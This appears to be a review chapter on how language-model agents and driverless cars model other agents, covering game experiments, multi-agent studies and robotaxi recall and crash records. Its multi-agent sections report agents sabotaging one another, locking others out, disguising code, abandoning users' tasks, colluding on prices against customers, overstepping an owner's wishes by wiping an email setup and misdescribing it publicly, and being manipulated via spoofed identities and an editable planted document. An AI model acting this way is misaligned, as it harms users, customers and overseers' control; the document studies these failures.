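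Using a correct belief in this game takes very little reasoning. A seeker who knows that the hider expects her to look on the left should look on the right. The experiment shows that GPT-5.4 can apply a useful belief but often fails to infer one from the history. It doesn't show how the model works internally. The 54 decisions came from only six matches, and decisions in the same match are related. GPT-5.4 was the latest OpenAI model that Xie and colleagues tested, so newer ones may have a smaller gap.

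A model's account of its reasoning can be consistent and still wrong. In another experiment, the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward Qwen2.5-7B for accurate forecasts and for making its forecast, best reply and final choice agree. The three agreed more than 99% of the time, but the forecasts had an error of 0.117, higher than the 0.078 from always forecasting 0.5, so the model was choosing replies that suited inaccurate forecasts.

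*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) found a similar split in repeated games in which each player cooperates or defects. The researchers used a probe, a small classifier applied to a model's internal activity, to estimate which kind of opponent the model had identified. Almost half the rounds against tit-for-tat ended with the model misidentifying its opponent. When it identified tit-for-tat correctly, it learned to reciprocate and cooperated.

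Models didn't always need to identify their opponents correctly, though. As with Albrecht and colleagues' two types of partner, a model that keeps cooperating can do well without learning whether its opponent would punish a defection forever or always cooperate. But it will miss the chance to exploit an opponent that always cooperates.

### Asking for the prediction first

If a model predicts well but doesn't use the prediction, asking it to write the prediction down before choosing might help. Akata and colleagues (2025) studied this in repeated games between two players. In one, known as Bach or Stravinsky, the players want to attend the same concert but prefer different composers. Suppose going together is worth 2 to the player who prefers that concert and 1 to the other, while going alone is worth 0. If they take turns choosing the concert, each averages 1.5 a round. If one player alternates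 while the other always goes to her own favourite, the first averages 0.5 and the second 1, so both do worse than by taking turns.

*Agentic Large Language Models* reports that in a study by Akata and colleagues, GPT-4 could describe the turn-taking solution when asked but didn't follow it in play. The study found that prompting a model to predict its partner's move could improve coordination, a remedy that needs no further training. However, better coordination isn't enough to tell whether the model followed its partner's changing intentions or just picked up the alternating pattern.

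Asking a model to predict its opponent doesn't always improve its play. Xie and colleagues compared a format that asks only for an action with one that also asks for the opponent's strategy, the opponent's next action and the best reply. Against the level-2 program, the longer format raised GPT-5.4's payoff by 9.0 points a match as hider and by 1.7 as seeker, though the smaller gain may be chance. The longer format lowered Qwen2.5-32B's payoff by 26.8 points as seeker and 31.9 as hider against the program that repeats wins and switches after losses. The Qwen comparisons used older runs with some differences in prompts and software, so the format may not explain the whole loss.

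Asking a model to predict its opponent's move will not help if the model then chooses the wrong reply. A seeker should go where it predicts the hider will be. When untrained Qwen2.5-7B wrote down both a prediction and a best reply as seeker, the two matched in only 394 of 1,000 decisions, fewer than the 500 expected by chance. As hider, it chose the correct reply to its own prediction in 959 of 1,000.

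### Expecting people to be rational

Tests against programs that follow fixed rules can't show how a language model misjudges people. Liu and colleagues (2024) compared the predictions of several leading language models with a large record of people's actual choices and found that the models overestimated how rational people are. The predictions matched the option with the highest average payoff more closely than people's choices did.

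Suppose most people prefer a certain $30 to an 80% chance of $40. The gamble is worth $32 on average, so a model in which people maximise their average winnings will predict the wrong choice for most of them. In traffic, such a model might overestimate the chance that a distracted or angry driver will yield, because a collision would be far worse for her than a short delay.

This is the language-model counterpart of setting β too high, which assumes that people act more rationally than they do. People make a similar assumption when they interpret each other's behaviour, so a model may agree closely with human judgements about why someone acted and still predict that person's next action badly.

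The models in that study date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may have less of this bias. Hide-and-seek against a Bayesian program can't show whether they do, because the program actually calculates its beliefs and usually favours the better action. To find out, researchers would have to repeat the study with current models and compare their predictions with people's actual choices.

### Building an explicit opponent model

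Instead of relying on a language model to keep track of an opponent in its head, designers can make it build a model that they can inspect. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SOM*, do this with a graph. At first, the graph has an arrow from each thing the agent can observe directly to the opponent's action. The method then works as follows:

1. After each of the opponent's actions, the language model writes a possible explanation for it.
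2. A second prompt extracts the intermediate steps from this explanation. In a number-guessing game, one step might be "expects the average to fall".
3. The program adds these steps to the graph, counts how often each one recurs and removes the less frequent ones.
4. To predict the next action, the language model works through the graph from observations to action. At each step, it receives similar examples from earlier rounds in which its prediction was correct.

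The researchers tested SOM with GPT-4o. In one game, a variant of the guessing game that illustrates level-k reasoning, the target was 80% of the average instead of two-thirds. Averaged over seven sets of opponents, GPT-4o won 53% of the time with SOM, 45% with a method that prompts it to reason recursively, 35% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning and 8% with no special prompting. In an auction where players bid for water to stay alive, it survived for an average of 7.8 rounds with SOM and 7.1 with recursive reasoning. All the methods had five practice games before the test.

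Cao and colleagues also added the parts of SOM one at a time in the number game. "Prediction deviation" measures how far the predictions were from the opponent's actual choices.

| Version | Prediction deviation | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 43.0% | 0.04 |
| With the starting graph | 30.4% | 0.19 |
| With intermediate steps | 27.1% | 0.51 |
| With less frequent steps removed | 26.9% | 0.54 |
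| With examples of successful reasoning | 25.3% | 0.61 |

The win rate rose as predictions improved, but not in proportion. The starting graph reduced the deviation by 12.6 points and raised the win rate by 0.15. Adding intermediate steps reduced the deviation by another 3.3 points but raised the win rate by 0.32. In a game where the closest number wins, a small improvement in prediction may be enough to beat the other players. The extra reasoning may also have helped GPT-4o choose its own number, separately from improving its predictions. The last two additions raised the win rate by less than the margin of 0.11 that the researchers report for the full method.

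A graph built by one model can also help another. Cao and colleagues gave the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 the graph and examples that GPT-4o had built while playing a particular opponent. Against the same opponent, Llama's prediction deviation was 45.8%, compared with 76.1% for step-by-step reasoning, and its win rate was 0.31, compared with 0.07.

SOM's weakness is that it stores every reasoning step that led to a correct prediction, even though a prediction can be right for the wrong reason. With the driver in the queue, SOM could store "he is courteous" after each of his seven yields and become more likely to reuse that explanation just as it stopped being useful. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the arrows show patterns in observed behaviour, not verified causes. The opponents in these tests were other language-model agents, so the results don't show how well SOM would model people.

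*BEDA* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a small trained network to estimate what the other side knows, and the language model uses that estimate to decide what to say. In one game, a keeper tries to mislead a burglar into opening the wrong container, and the network estimates which facts the burglar doesn't know. The researchers also tested a version with random beliefs, for much the same reason that Xie and colleagues used beliefs from other matches. GPT-4.1-nano misled the burglar in 52.7% of games without belief estimates, 59.3% with random ones and 73.3% with BEDA. About a third of the improvement therefore appeared with random beliefs.

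In a cooperative game where two agents try to identify their mutual friend, BEDA raised GPT-4's success rate from 75.0% to 82.5% but lowered Qwen2.5-7B's from 33.3% to 31.9%. Wrong beliefs could be worse than none, as GPT-4o-mini's success rate fell from 68.8% to 33.3% when it was given random beliefs. BEDA also gets more help than most agents would, because the researchers supply the list of possible facts and train the network on conversations in which they know what each side believes.

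## Experiments with language-model agents in a shared system

Agents that share a computer system can delete each other's work, mislead each other or ask each other what they want, whereas an agent playing hide-and-seek can affect its opponent only by choosing a place. Researchers who write the agents' instructions know what each agent is trying to do, so they can compare that goal with what the other agents believe it to be.

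### Three agents and one backend

*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents received incompatible tasks. Each run used three copies of the same model, each on its own virtual machine. All three had to rewrite the same backend, the server side of an application, which ran on a fourth machine. Each was told to use a different programming language, such as Rust, Go or TypeScript, and at first none knew that the others existed. Anthropic tested each model in 120 four-hour runs.

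According to Anthropic, all the models quickly assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They began to protect their own work and sabotage the others' by shutting down programs, cutting off access and disguising their own code as another agent's.

Anthropic counted a run as settled by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if they all agreed on a resolution. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its runs, and Sonnet 5 had the next-highest share of truces. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview settled within two hours.

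The 98% figure measures only how the runs ended, so a run that ended in a truce could still include a lot of sabotage. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent locked the others out and later undid the lockout.

Agents ended the conflict when they recognised that the others had incompatible instructions and weren't hostile. They removed their malicious code, explained the conflict in notes, often with an apology, and asked for a human to step in. In several Mythos 5 runs, they instead held a contest to see which language performed best, and the losers gave up the tasks their users had set. In one of these runs, the Rust agent looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others but would probably favour Rust. It was modelling the others to win, so even a peaceful settlement may not be what the users would have wanted.

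### Did a wrong inference cause the sabotage?

According to Anthropic, the agents mistook each other for saboteurs. But an agent trying only to finish its task might have acted the same way without believing that the others were saboteurs.

The belief that "they are blocking me on purpose" was wrong at first. An agent that replaced another's version with its own would have installed its own even if the other version had been about to disappear anyway, so the damage was a side effect by Ward and colleagues' test. Locking another agent out, however, serves only to stop that agent. The belief therefore became true after the first lockout, which the original mistake may have helped cause.

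Being overwritten is also weak evidence of hostility. Suppose an agent assigns a probability of 0.2 to the other agents being hostile and 0.8 to their having conflicting instructions. If they are hostile, they overwrite the agent's work at each opportunity with probability 0.95, and if they have conflicting instructions, they do so with probability 0.9. Five overwrites in a row raise the probability of hostility only to 0.25. Asking the others about their task would be much more informative. If an agent with conflicting instructions explains its task with probability 0.8 when asked, and a hostile one gives the same explanation with probability 0.1, one such explanation lowers the probability of hostility from 0.2 to 0.03.

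However, the agent's belief about the others' motives may not have affected its decision. Suppose locking the others out raises its chance of finishing from 0.3 to 0.9, whatever their motives. An agent that values only finishing will lock them out whether or not it thinks they are hostile. In one run, Mythos Preview considered cutting off the others' access without treating them as enemies. It noted that this was "potentially harmful to real colleagues", but weighed that against an endless fight over the live system.

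The truces fit a wrong inference better, since the agents stopped once they understood each other's instructions. But models that are better at recognising others' goals may also be better at stopping when they should. Anthropic suspects that both abilities matter. Comparing models can't separate their effects, because the models also differ in many other ways.

Anthropic reports no control condition for this experiment. In the most useful one, experimenters would tell the agents at the start that the others are colleagues with legitimate but conflicting tasks, and change nothing else. The message must not suggest stopping or asking for help, because that suggestion could also make the agents less persistent. The table shows what each explanation predicts for this and two other controls.

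| Condition | Sabotage if wrong beliefs cause it | Sabotage if persistence causes it |
|---|---|---|
| Original experiment | Frequent | Frequent |
| Agents know that the others are colleagues with conflicting tasks | Much rarer | Still frequent |
| A scheduled program, with no other agents, keeps undoing the work | Rare | Frequent |
| Agents know nothing about the others but may stop and report a problem | Still frequent | Much rarer |

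With 120 runs per condition, if the share of runs with sabotage fell from 60% to 40%, the difference would be about three standard errors, so the experiment wouldn't need to be larger. If sabotage fell partway in both the second and fourth rows, both causes would be contributing. The third row is a less direct comparison, because disabling a scheduled program is less serious than locking out a colleague.

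Researchers could also measure the belief directly. They could give a separate copy of the agent the record up to just before its first hostile act, then ask the copy what the other agents want. This would not disturb the run.

### Actors and observers

Each agent in the codebase had access to its reasons for overwriting the others' work, but saw only the results when the others overwrote its own. Psychologists have found that people in this position tend to blame their own failures on circumstances and other people's on character, a bias called actor-observer asymmetry.

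In *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for this asymmetry in language models. They used GPT-5.1 to write 200 records of failures with no clear cause, such as a timeout that could be due to a slow server or bad code. Each model judged every record twice, once as the agent that had failed and once as an outside reviewer. Both times it had to choose between an internal cause (the agent's own fault) and an external one.

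In the 100 records that involved two AI agents, the six models blamed circumstances when they were the actor but blamed the agent when they were the reviewer in 23% to 31% of cases. The reverse happened in 3% to 10%. If the models had been randomly inconsistent, the two patterns should have been about equally common, so the difference is good evidence of a bias. The forced choice may exaggerate the bias, since a model that considered both causes equally likely still had to pick one.

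In the other 100 records, an agent had failed a human user. GPT-5.1 showed the asymmetry in only 5% of these because it blamed the agent from both points of view in 94%. This consistency doesn't show that its judgements were better.

Li and colleagues then used tasks where they could check what had caused an error. An agent answered questions from documents that another part of the system had retrieved. A wrong answer counted as the agent's fault only if the agent had received the necessary evidence. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to write down the reaction its role suggested, argue against it, and decide from the evidence. On financial questions, the trained model identified the cause correctly 71.2% of the time, compared with 50.0% for the untrained model when it considered both roles. The asymmetry fell from 22.7% to 5.4%.

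On database questions, accuracy rose from 35.4% to 61.4%. However, 672 of the 1,034 examples in that test set had no failure to explain. If the score covers the whole set, always answering "no failure" would have scored 65%. In these later tests, the models were also prompted to act as a defensive executor or a critical observer, so some of the asymmetry may reflect those instructions.

The same bias could have contributed to the fight over the backend. An agent might excuse its own overwriting as part of its task but treat another agent's as an attack. Li and colleagues tested blame for failures, not beliefs about hostility, so their results don't establish this.

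### The lying scout and the lone expert

Anthropic also tested whether agents know whom to trust. In one experiment, an agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, relying only on reports from four scripted scouts. The reports partly overlapped, and one scout lied at a fixed rate. Nobody warned the agent that any source might be unreliable, so it could find the liar only by noticing that one scout's reports contradicted the others'.

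As one scout lied more often, the Sonnet models' routing accuracy fell to 0.62, while Mythos 5's stayed near 0.85. Anthropic compared each model with a rule that trusts every scout and a rule that ignores the liar once two other scouts contradict it. Newer models closed more of the gap between the accuracy of naive trust and the best possible accuracy.

In a second experiment, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts everyone knew favoured the wrong option, while facts known only to individual members showed the other was better. In 400 runs per model, a majority voted for the right option about 85% of the time with Mythos 5 and 17% to 36% of the time with the other models. A single coin toss for the group would have been right half the time. An agent that had all the facts and decided alone was right almost every time, so the models could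 use the evidence once they had it.

An agent that became more suspicious of anyone who disagreed with the majority would do better in the first experiment and worse in the second. Suppose option B has a 0.2 probability of being right on the available evidence, and one source then reports something that favours B. An honest source would make this report with probability 0.8 if B were right and 0.04 if B were wrong. An unreliable source would make it half the time in either case.

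| Probability that the source is honest | Probability of B after the report | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.76 | B |
| 0.50 | 0.38 | A |

The agent's choice changes when its estimate of the probability that the source is honest crosses about 0.70. The estimate needs to be below that threshold for the lying scout and above it for the lone expert, so no general level of suspicion is right for both.

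An agent can sometimes tell the lying scout from the expert by checking what each one contradicts. The scout's lies contradict facts that other scouts report, and the contradictions accumulate over several decisions. The expert adds a fact that the others don't have, which contradicts their conclusion but can be consistent with all of their facts.

Trust may not be the only problem in the group experiment, because the expert may not have shared what it knew. Anthropic compares the results with studies of people, in which group members either never mention what only they know or fail to press the point once a consensus has formed. To find out which happened, researchers would need to check whether the decisive fact appeared in the discussion before the vote.

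### A deceptive adviser

In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Oktar and colleagues (2026) tested advisers that tried to persuade the listener, whereas the lying scout only gave false reports. Their first experiments used Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull a box, so pushing one into the wrong corner can make the puzzle impossible. One language model played while another gave advice. The adviser received the correct solution, so its score depended on its skill at persuading rather than at solving the puzzle.

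Five models took turns as player and adviser on ten puzzles. Players solved 88% of puzzles on average with a helpful adviser and 37% with a malicious one. Skill at the puzzles did not necessarily protect a player from malicious advice. Without advice, GPT-5 solved every puzzle and Grok 4 Fast solved 98%. Their scores imply that with malicious advisers, GPT-5 solved 88% and Grok 4 Fast only 24%.

Warning players that the adviser might be malicious helped some models much more than others. Robinson and colleagues scored each player's "vigilance" from −1 to 1, giving credit for following good advice and ignoring bad advice. The warning raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 0.03 to 0.63, but DeepSeek R1's only from 0.16 to 0.18. Compared with when they had no advice, players generally wrote more reasoning when they resisted bad advice and solved a puzzle, and generally wrote less when bad advice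 made them fail a puzzle they could otherwise solve.

A later version of the study added three tasks closer to real work: avoiding scam websites, choosing which code change to accept, and choosing between online sales listings. Six newer models solved 71.2% of these tasks without advice, 91.1% with good advice and 30.6% with bad advice. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 75% of the web tasks without advice and none with a malicious adviser.

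The models could tell good actions from bad ones when asked directly. On average, they rated the malicious adviser's recommended actions −0.47 and the helpful adviser's +0.54. As in rock, paper, scissors, there was a gap between what the models knew and what they did.

Robinson and colleagues tried two ways to close the gap, the warning and a "vigilance harness", which uses the model's own ratings of actions and an estimate of how well the agent performs without advice. The table shows the share of tasks solved.

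| Safeguard | Malicious adviser | Helpful adviser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.6% | 91.1% |
| Warning | 48.7% | 75.5% |
| Harness, with ability measured | 66.9% | 73.9% |
| Harness, with ability set at 0.2 | 1.4% | 73.6% |
| Harness, with ability set at 0.8 | 68.1% | 65.6% |

When the harness used the agent's measured ability, it more than doubled the success rate with a malicious adviser. But the success rates with good and malicious advisers were both close to the 71.2% that agents achieved alone, so the harness worked largely by reducing the influence of advice, and most of the benefit of good advice disappeared. The harness can do serious harm if its designers underestimate the agent's ability. When ability was set to 0.2, agents with a malicious adviser failed almost every task.

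Whether the harness is worthwhile depends on what share of advisers are malicious. If only solved tasks count, an agent should use no safeguard when that share is below about 32%, use the harness when it is between about 32% and 39%, and ignore all advice when it is higher. These limits are rough because the experiment had so few tasks. They would be lower if following bad advice did much more harm than missing good advice, as it might with a scam.

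### When the others are copies

When all the agents are copies of one model, each can predict the others fairly well from what it would do itself. Anthropic found that copies often made the same choice even when they had many options. When 30 agents started building a game at the same time, 18 gave their branch (a separate line of work on the code) the same name, "mvp-game-loop".

Copies of an agent that reason in the same way can predict that they will all choose the same name and still clash. If one expects the others to choose that name and switches to its second choice, the others will switch to it too. They need something that differs between them, such as a unique number for each agent or a random choice.

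In another experiment, agents competed to run jobs on a system with limited capacity. An agent might benefit from checking for a free place more often if the others carried on as before, but the agents flooded the system with automatic requests, 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted 117 of their 2.4 million job requests.

Coordination between copies can also harm other people. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell goods in a simulated market and told them to maximise their own profits. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. They still matched each other's prices to the penny when they couldn't communicate directly, by reading the public listings. The sellers predicted each other well enough to avoid a price war, and customers paid more.

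Agents can also avoid conflict by working mostly separately. In groups of 80 working on a game, agents using Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 code changes, but most were never merged into the shared version. Agents using Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents edited each other's files substantially and still merged most of their changes. A high merge rate alone is therefore poor evidence that agents can anticipate each other's work.

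### Two weeks in a live laboratory

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave agents fewer restrictions and let people try to trick them. The six agents, using Claude Opus 4.6 or the open model Kimi K2.5, had email accounts, long-term memory, control of a virtual machine and access to the chat service Discord. Each had a human owner. Twenty researchers interacted with the agents for two weeks, and many tried to make them fail. The study aimed to find out which failures could happen, so it didn't measure how often they would.

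Some agents misjudged who they were dealing with. When a researcher adopted the display name of an agent's owner, the agent noticed that the account's permanent ID was wrong and refused to cooperate. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where the agent could not see the earlier conversation. This time the agent did not check the ID, although it was still available, and accepted the name and tone as proof of identity. It deleted its own memory files on request and let the researcher reassign administrative access.

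Another agent judged a request by its wording and missed its purpose. It refused to give a stranger the social security number in an email, then forwarded the whole email, including the number. But agents resisted many attempts to manipulate them. One rejected more than 14 variations of a trick that used false signs of authority, such as fake system commands.

In another case, a researcher asked an agent called Ash to keep a secret and later to delete the email that contained it. Ash had no tool for deleting a single email, so it wiped its own email setup with the researcher's approval. The message was still on the mail provider's server. Ash's owner had not asked for any of this and had to reinstall the email software.

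Afterwards, Ash described the episode in a public post as evidence that it would refuse harmful requests, even from people in authority. An agent outside the laboratory put Ash on an "arrests" list for stealing credentials, although the secret's owner had requested the deletion. The two accounts differ much as actor-observer asymmetry would predict, but a single case can't show that the bias caused the difference.

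Two agents called Doug and Mira corrected a wrong model of each other. Doug had learned to download research papers and tried to teach Mira at a researcher's request. In its first instructions, Doug assumed that Mira's machine was set up like its own, but Mira had no browser, and the website blocked Mira's download. Mira reported exactly what had failed, and Doug suggested another address, which worked. In a separate exchange, one of the two warned that the other was complying with a researcher who was manipulating it, and they agreed on a shared safety policy.

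Agents can also pass on misplaced trust. A researcher persuaded an agent named Ash to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server and store a link to the document in its memory. The researcher could still edit the document, and later added instructions that led Ash to try to shut down other agents and remove people from the server. Ash also shared the link with another agent without being asked. That agent might have had good reason to trust Ash, but the instructions came from the researcher.

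## Records of systems in use

Driverless taxis provide the fullest public record of how agent models fail outside experiments. In the United States, their operators must report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and file a report when they recall vehicles over a safety defect. A recall of these cars usually means a software update, which the operators install themselves because they own the fleets.

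### Perception, prediction and planning

The software in a driverless car works in three steps. Perception turns sensor readings into a list of objects, each with a type, position and speed. Prediction estimates where each object will go next. Planning then chooses the car's path. When the car is merging, prediction estimates the probability that the other driver will yield, and planning determines whether that probability is high enough to merge.

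Many failures have nothing to do with predicting others. In May 2024, a Waymo car hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over in a Phoenix alley, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024). Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers six events in April 2026 in which its cars did not recognise ramp-closure signs and drove into freeway construction zones. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, disclosed in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) that its software might not detect heavy smoke at the scene of an emergency, which is also a perception problem. Zoox's earlier *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025) concerns cars that crossed lane lines unnecessarily near intersections, which suggests a planning fault.

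### Collisions that followed a wrong prediction

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle across the road away from a crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigated the crash, published its final report as *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car's radar first detected her about 5.6 seconds before the impact (Fortune, 2019). The software classified her as a vehicle, then changed its classification several times. Investigators concluded that these changes prevented it from correctly predicting her path (Streetsblog SF, 2019). It identified a bicycle moving into the car's path only 1.2 seconds before the impact. By then it was too late to brake safely, according to WUNC's *Feds Say Self-Driving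 Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* (2019).

The failure began in perception, because the software never classified her as a pedestrian. It also could not have made the right prediction, because the NTSB found that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". Like the driver in the queue, she belonged to a type missing from the system's model, so watching her for another four seconds could not have corrected the prediction.

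Other safeguards failed too. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* records that Volvo's built-in collision-avoidance systems were not active and that the safety driver braked only after the impact. Uber later made extensive changes to its software.

Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023) gives a clearer account of what the software predicted. On 23 March 2023, an articulated bus, which has a joint in the middle, pulled out of a stop in San Francisco in front of a Cruise car. The car had detected both halves of the bus, but as the bus entered the car's lane, the rear half hid the front half. The software kept predicting that the hidden front half would drive on and that the rear half would follow it. But the bus was slowing down, and the car braked too late and hit its rear. Cruise traced the fault to software it had released in January, and updated all 300 affected vehicles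 two days after the crash.

Waymo's cars made a similar mistake in Phoenix on 11 December 2023. A tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car coming up behind wrongly predicted how the pickup would move and hit it. The tow truck carried on, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt. Towed vehicles normally follow in line behind the truck, but this pickup persistently did not, as Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) explains. Waymo updated all 444 affected cars over the following month.

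Two cars running the same software will make the same mistake whenever they meet the same situation, whereas two human drivers would make it within minutes of each other only by coincidence. The first collision did nothing to prevent the second, but one update corrects every car.

On 8 April 2025, an empty Zoox robotaxi collided with a passenger car in Las Vegas, and nobody was hurt. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) describes a defect in how the robotaxi predicts other drivers' movements. When a driver edges out of a driveway and then stops, the robotaxi may make "an inaccurately confident prediction" that the driver will continue into its lane. It then plans its path around a movement that never happens and can't respond in time.

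Zoox stopped all its driverless cars, found in simulation that the problem occurred only above 40 mph, and at first resumed service only on slower roads. It finished updating the software on 17 April. Speed would matter if the robotaxi needs time to recover from its mistake, since a slower car can stop in a much shorter distance. A less confident prediction might also have kept both possibilities open, as a contingency plan does.

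These collisions call for different kinds of agent model. The Las Vegas robotaxi needed a better estimate of whether a driver would go. Better inference of intentions would have helped little with the towed pickup or the bus, because the pickup had no goal of its own and the mistake about the bus concerned how its two halves were moving.

Excessive caution can also end in a collision. In April 2024, a Zoox test car in Las Vegas braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist beside it, and a motorcyclist who was accelerating, apparently to overtake, hit the car from behind. Zoox introduced an interim fix the next day.

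### Cars that drove past school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. Waymo's cars do this, but they are also designed to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a software release in August 2025 changed "the method for predicting the intended behavior of other agents". After that, some cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus calculated that they were in its way. The bus was waiting for children, so this wrong inference about its intention led the cars to drive on when it was dangerous to do so.

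NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a Waymo car stopped for a school bus and then steered around the front of it, near students getting off. Austin's school district had documented 19 incidents by late November, according to an NHTSA email to Waymo (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations related to the faulty behaviour and reported no collisions.

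Waymo finished installing a fix on 17 November. The fix changed how the car uses the prediction, so that keeping out of the way no longer takes priority over staying stopped for a school bus with its signals on. This is a sensible way to handle an unreliable model because, if the rule works, the car stays stopped even when it wrongly infers that the bus driver wants to move. Li and Huang's poker program similarly limits its losses whatever its opponent model predicts. Waymo mentions other improvements around school buses but doesn't say whether it also corrected the prediction.

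On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin passed a school bus, apparently for a different reason than in the earlier incidents. The car stopped and sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) shows that the immediate error was the assistant's misperception of the scene. To a bystander, the incident would have looked the same as the earlier ones. When the NTSB published this preliminary account in March, it had not determined the probable cause.

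In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether the company's software fix for school bus violations was adequate. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. NHTSA has closed its first investigation in favour of the new one and has not published the total number of incidents, according to the blog Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

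"Most" is hard to interpret without the total or the dates. If there were 20 incidents in the two months before the fix and 30 in the ten months after it, most would have come after the fix even though the rate fell from ten a month to three. The later incidents show that the fix didn't end the problem, but not whether the original prediction error persisted, because a remote assistant's wrong answer would add to the same count.

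### A child behind a line of cars

On 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car was driving at 17 mph past a queue of cars near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. A nine-year-old girl got out on the far side of the fifth car in the queue and hurried into the road between that car and the large SUV in front of it. The Waymo car braked but hit her. She had minor injuries and walked to the kerb. The speed limit was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended only about 12 metres back, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026).

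The queue probably hid her until she entered the road, so the car had no behaviour from which to predict her path, but it did have information about the setting. In *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), NHTSA asks whether the car showed appropriate caution, given that it was near a school at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby. In Bayesian terms, the question is whether the car's prior probability for a hidden child was high enough, and whether it drove accordingly.

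Whether a car can stop in time depends heavily on its speed. Suppose a child steps out 5 metres ahead, and the car takes 0.3 seconds to respond and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared. From 17 mph it needs 6.4 metres to stop, so it hits her at about 10 mph. From 10 mph it needs 2.8 metres and stops before reaching her.

A car that slowed to 10 mph beside every parked vehicle would be a poor taxi, and would have a mild form of the freezing robot problem. Whether it should slow down depends on how likely it is that a child is hidden from view. If a collision is 100,000 times as bad as slowing down, the car should slow down whenever the probability of a collision that this would prevent is above 1 in 100,000. For a row of parked cars outside a school, that probability could be below the threshold at midnight and far above it at 8.30 in the morning.

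The NTSB described its investigation as open in March 2026, and the Reuters report in November gave no outcome for NHTSA's. Until investigators establish when the car could first have detected the girl and what it predicted, the crash can't be counted as a failure of prediction.

### Crashes per mile

People also drive past school buses. Five other vehicles passed the one in Austin on 12 January. Researchers need crash rates to find out whether driverless cars do better or worse than people overall.

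*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in the same areas between 2021 and 2024. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety released the study as a preprint in July 2026, before peer review. Human crash figures come from police records, but driverless-car companies had to report even trivial contacts. The researchers therefore read the companies' reports and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each crash. They judged that only 22% of the 736 crashes they assessed would or might have been reported to the police. Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver, which had covered about 50 million miles. The table gives crashes per million miles, excluding freeways.

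| Area | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| All four | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

The Austin figure is based on only two crashes. Allowing for the margin of error, the overall rate was 60% to 75% lower, and earlier studies using other methods also found lower rates. The researchers judged that the Waymo car was not the main contributor in 54 of the 64 crashes.

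Some types of crash are more informative about prediction. In two-vehicle crashes, Waymo cars hit another vehicle from behind only twice, 91% less often than human drivers did, so mistakes like Cruise's with the bus must have been rare. Waymo cars were also hit from behind 40% less often than human-driven cars, though the margin of error is just wide enough to include no difference. Such crashes should have been unusually common if Waymo cars often braked for predicted movements that never happened.

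The figures are much less informative about pedestrians and cyclists, whose movements may be harder to predict. They include one crash with a pedestrian and three with cyclists. With so few crashes, the true rate for cyclists could be anywhere from 62% below the human rate to 3.7 times that rate.

Fifty million miles is also too short a distance to compare deaths. Waymo had no fatal crashes over that distance, but at the human rate in the study, only about 1.1 would be expected, and the chance of having none would be one in three. Waymo's cars have since been involved in fatal crashes in San Francisco, Arizona and Dallas, but Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of them, according to the L.A. Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026).

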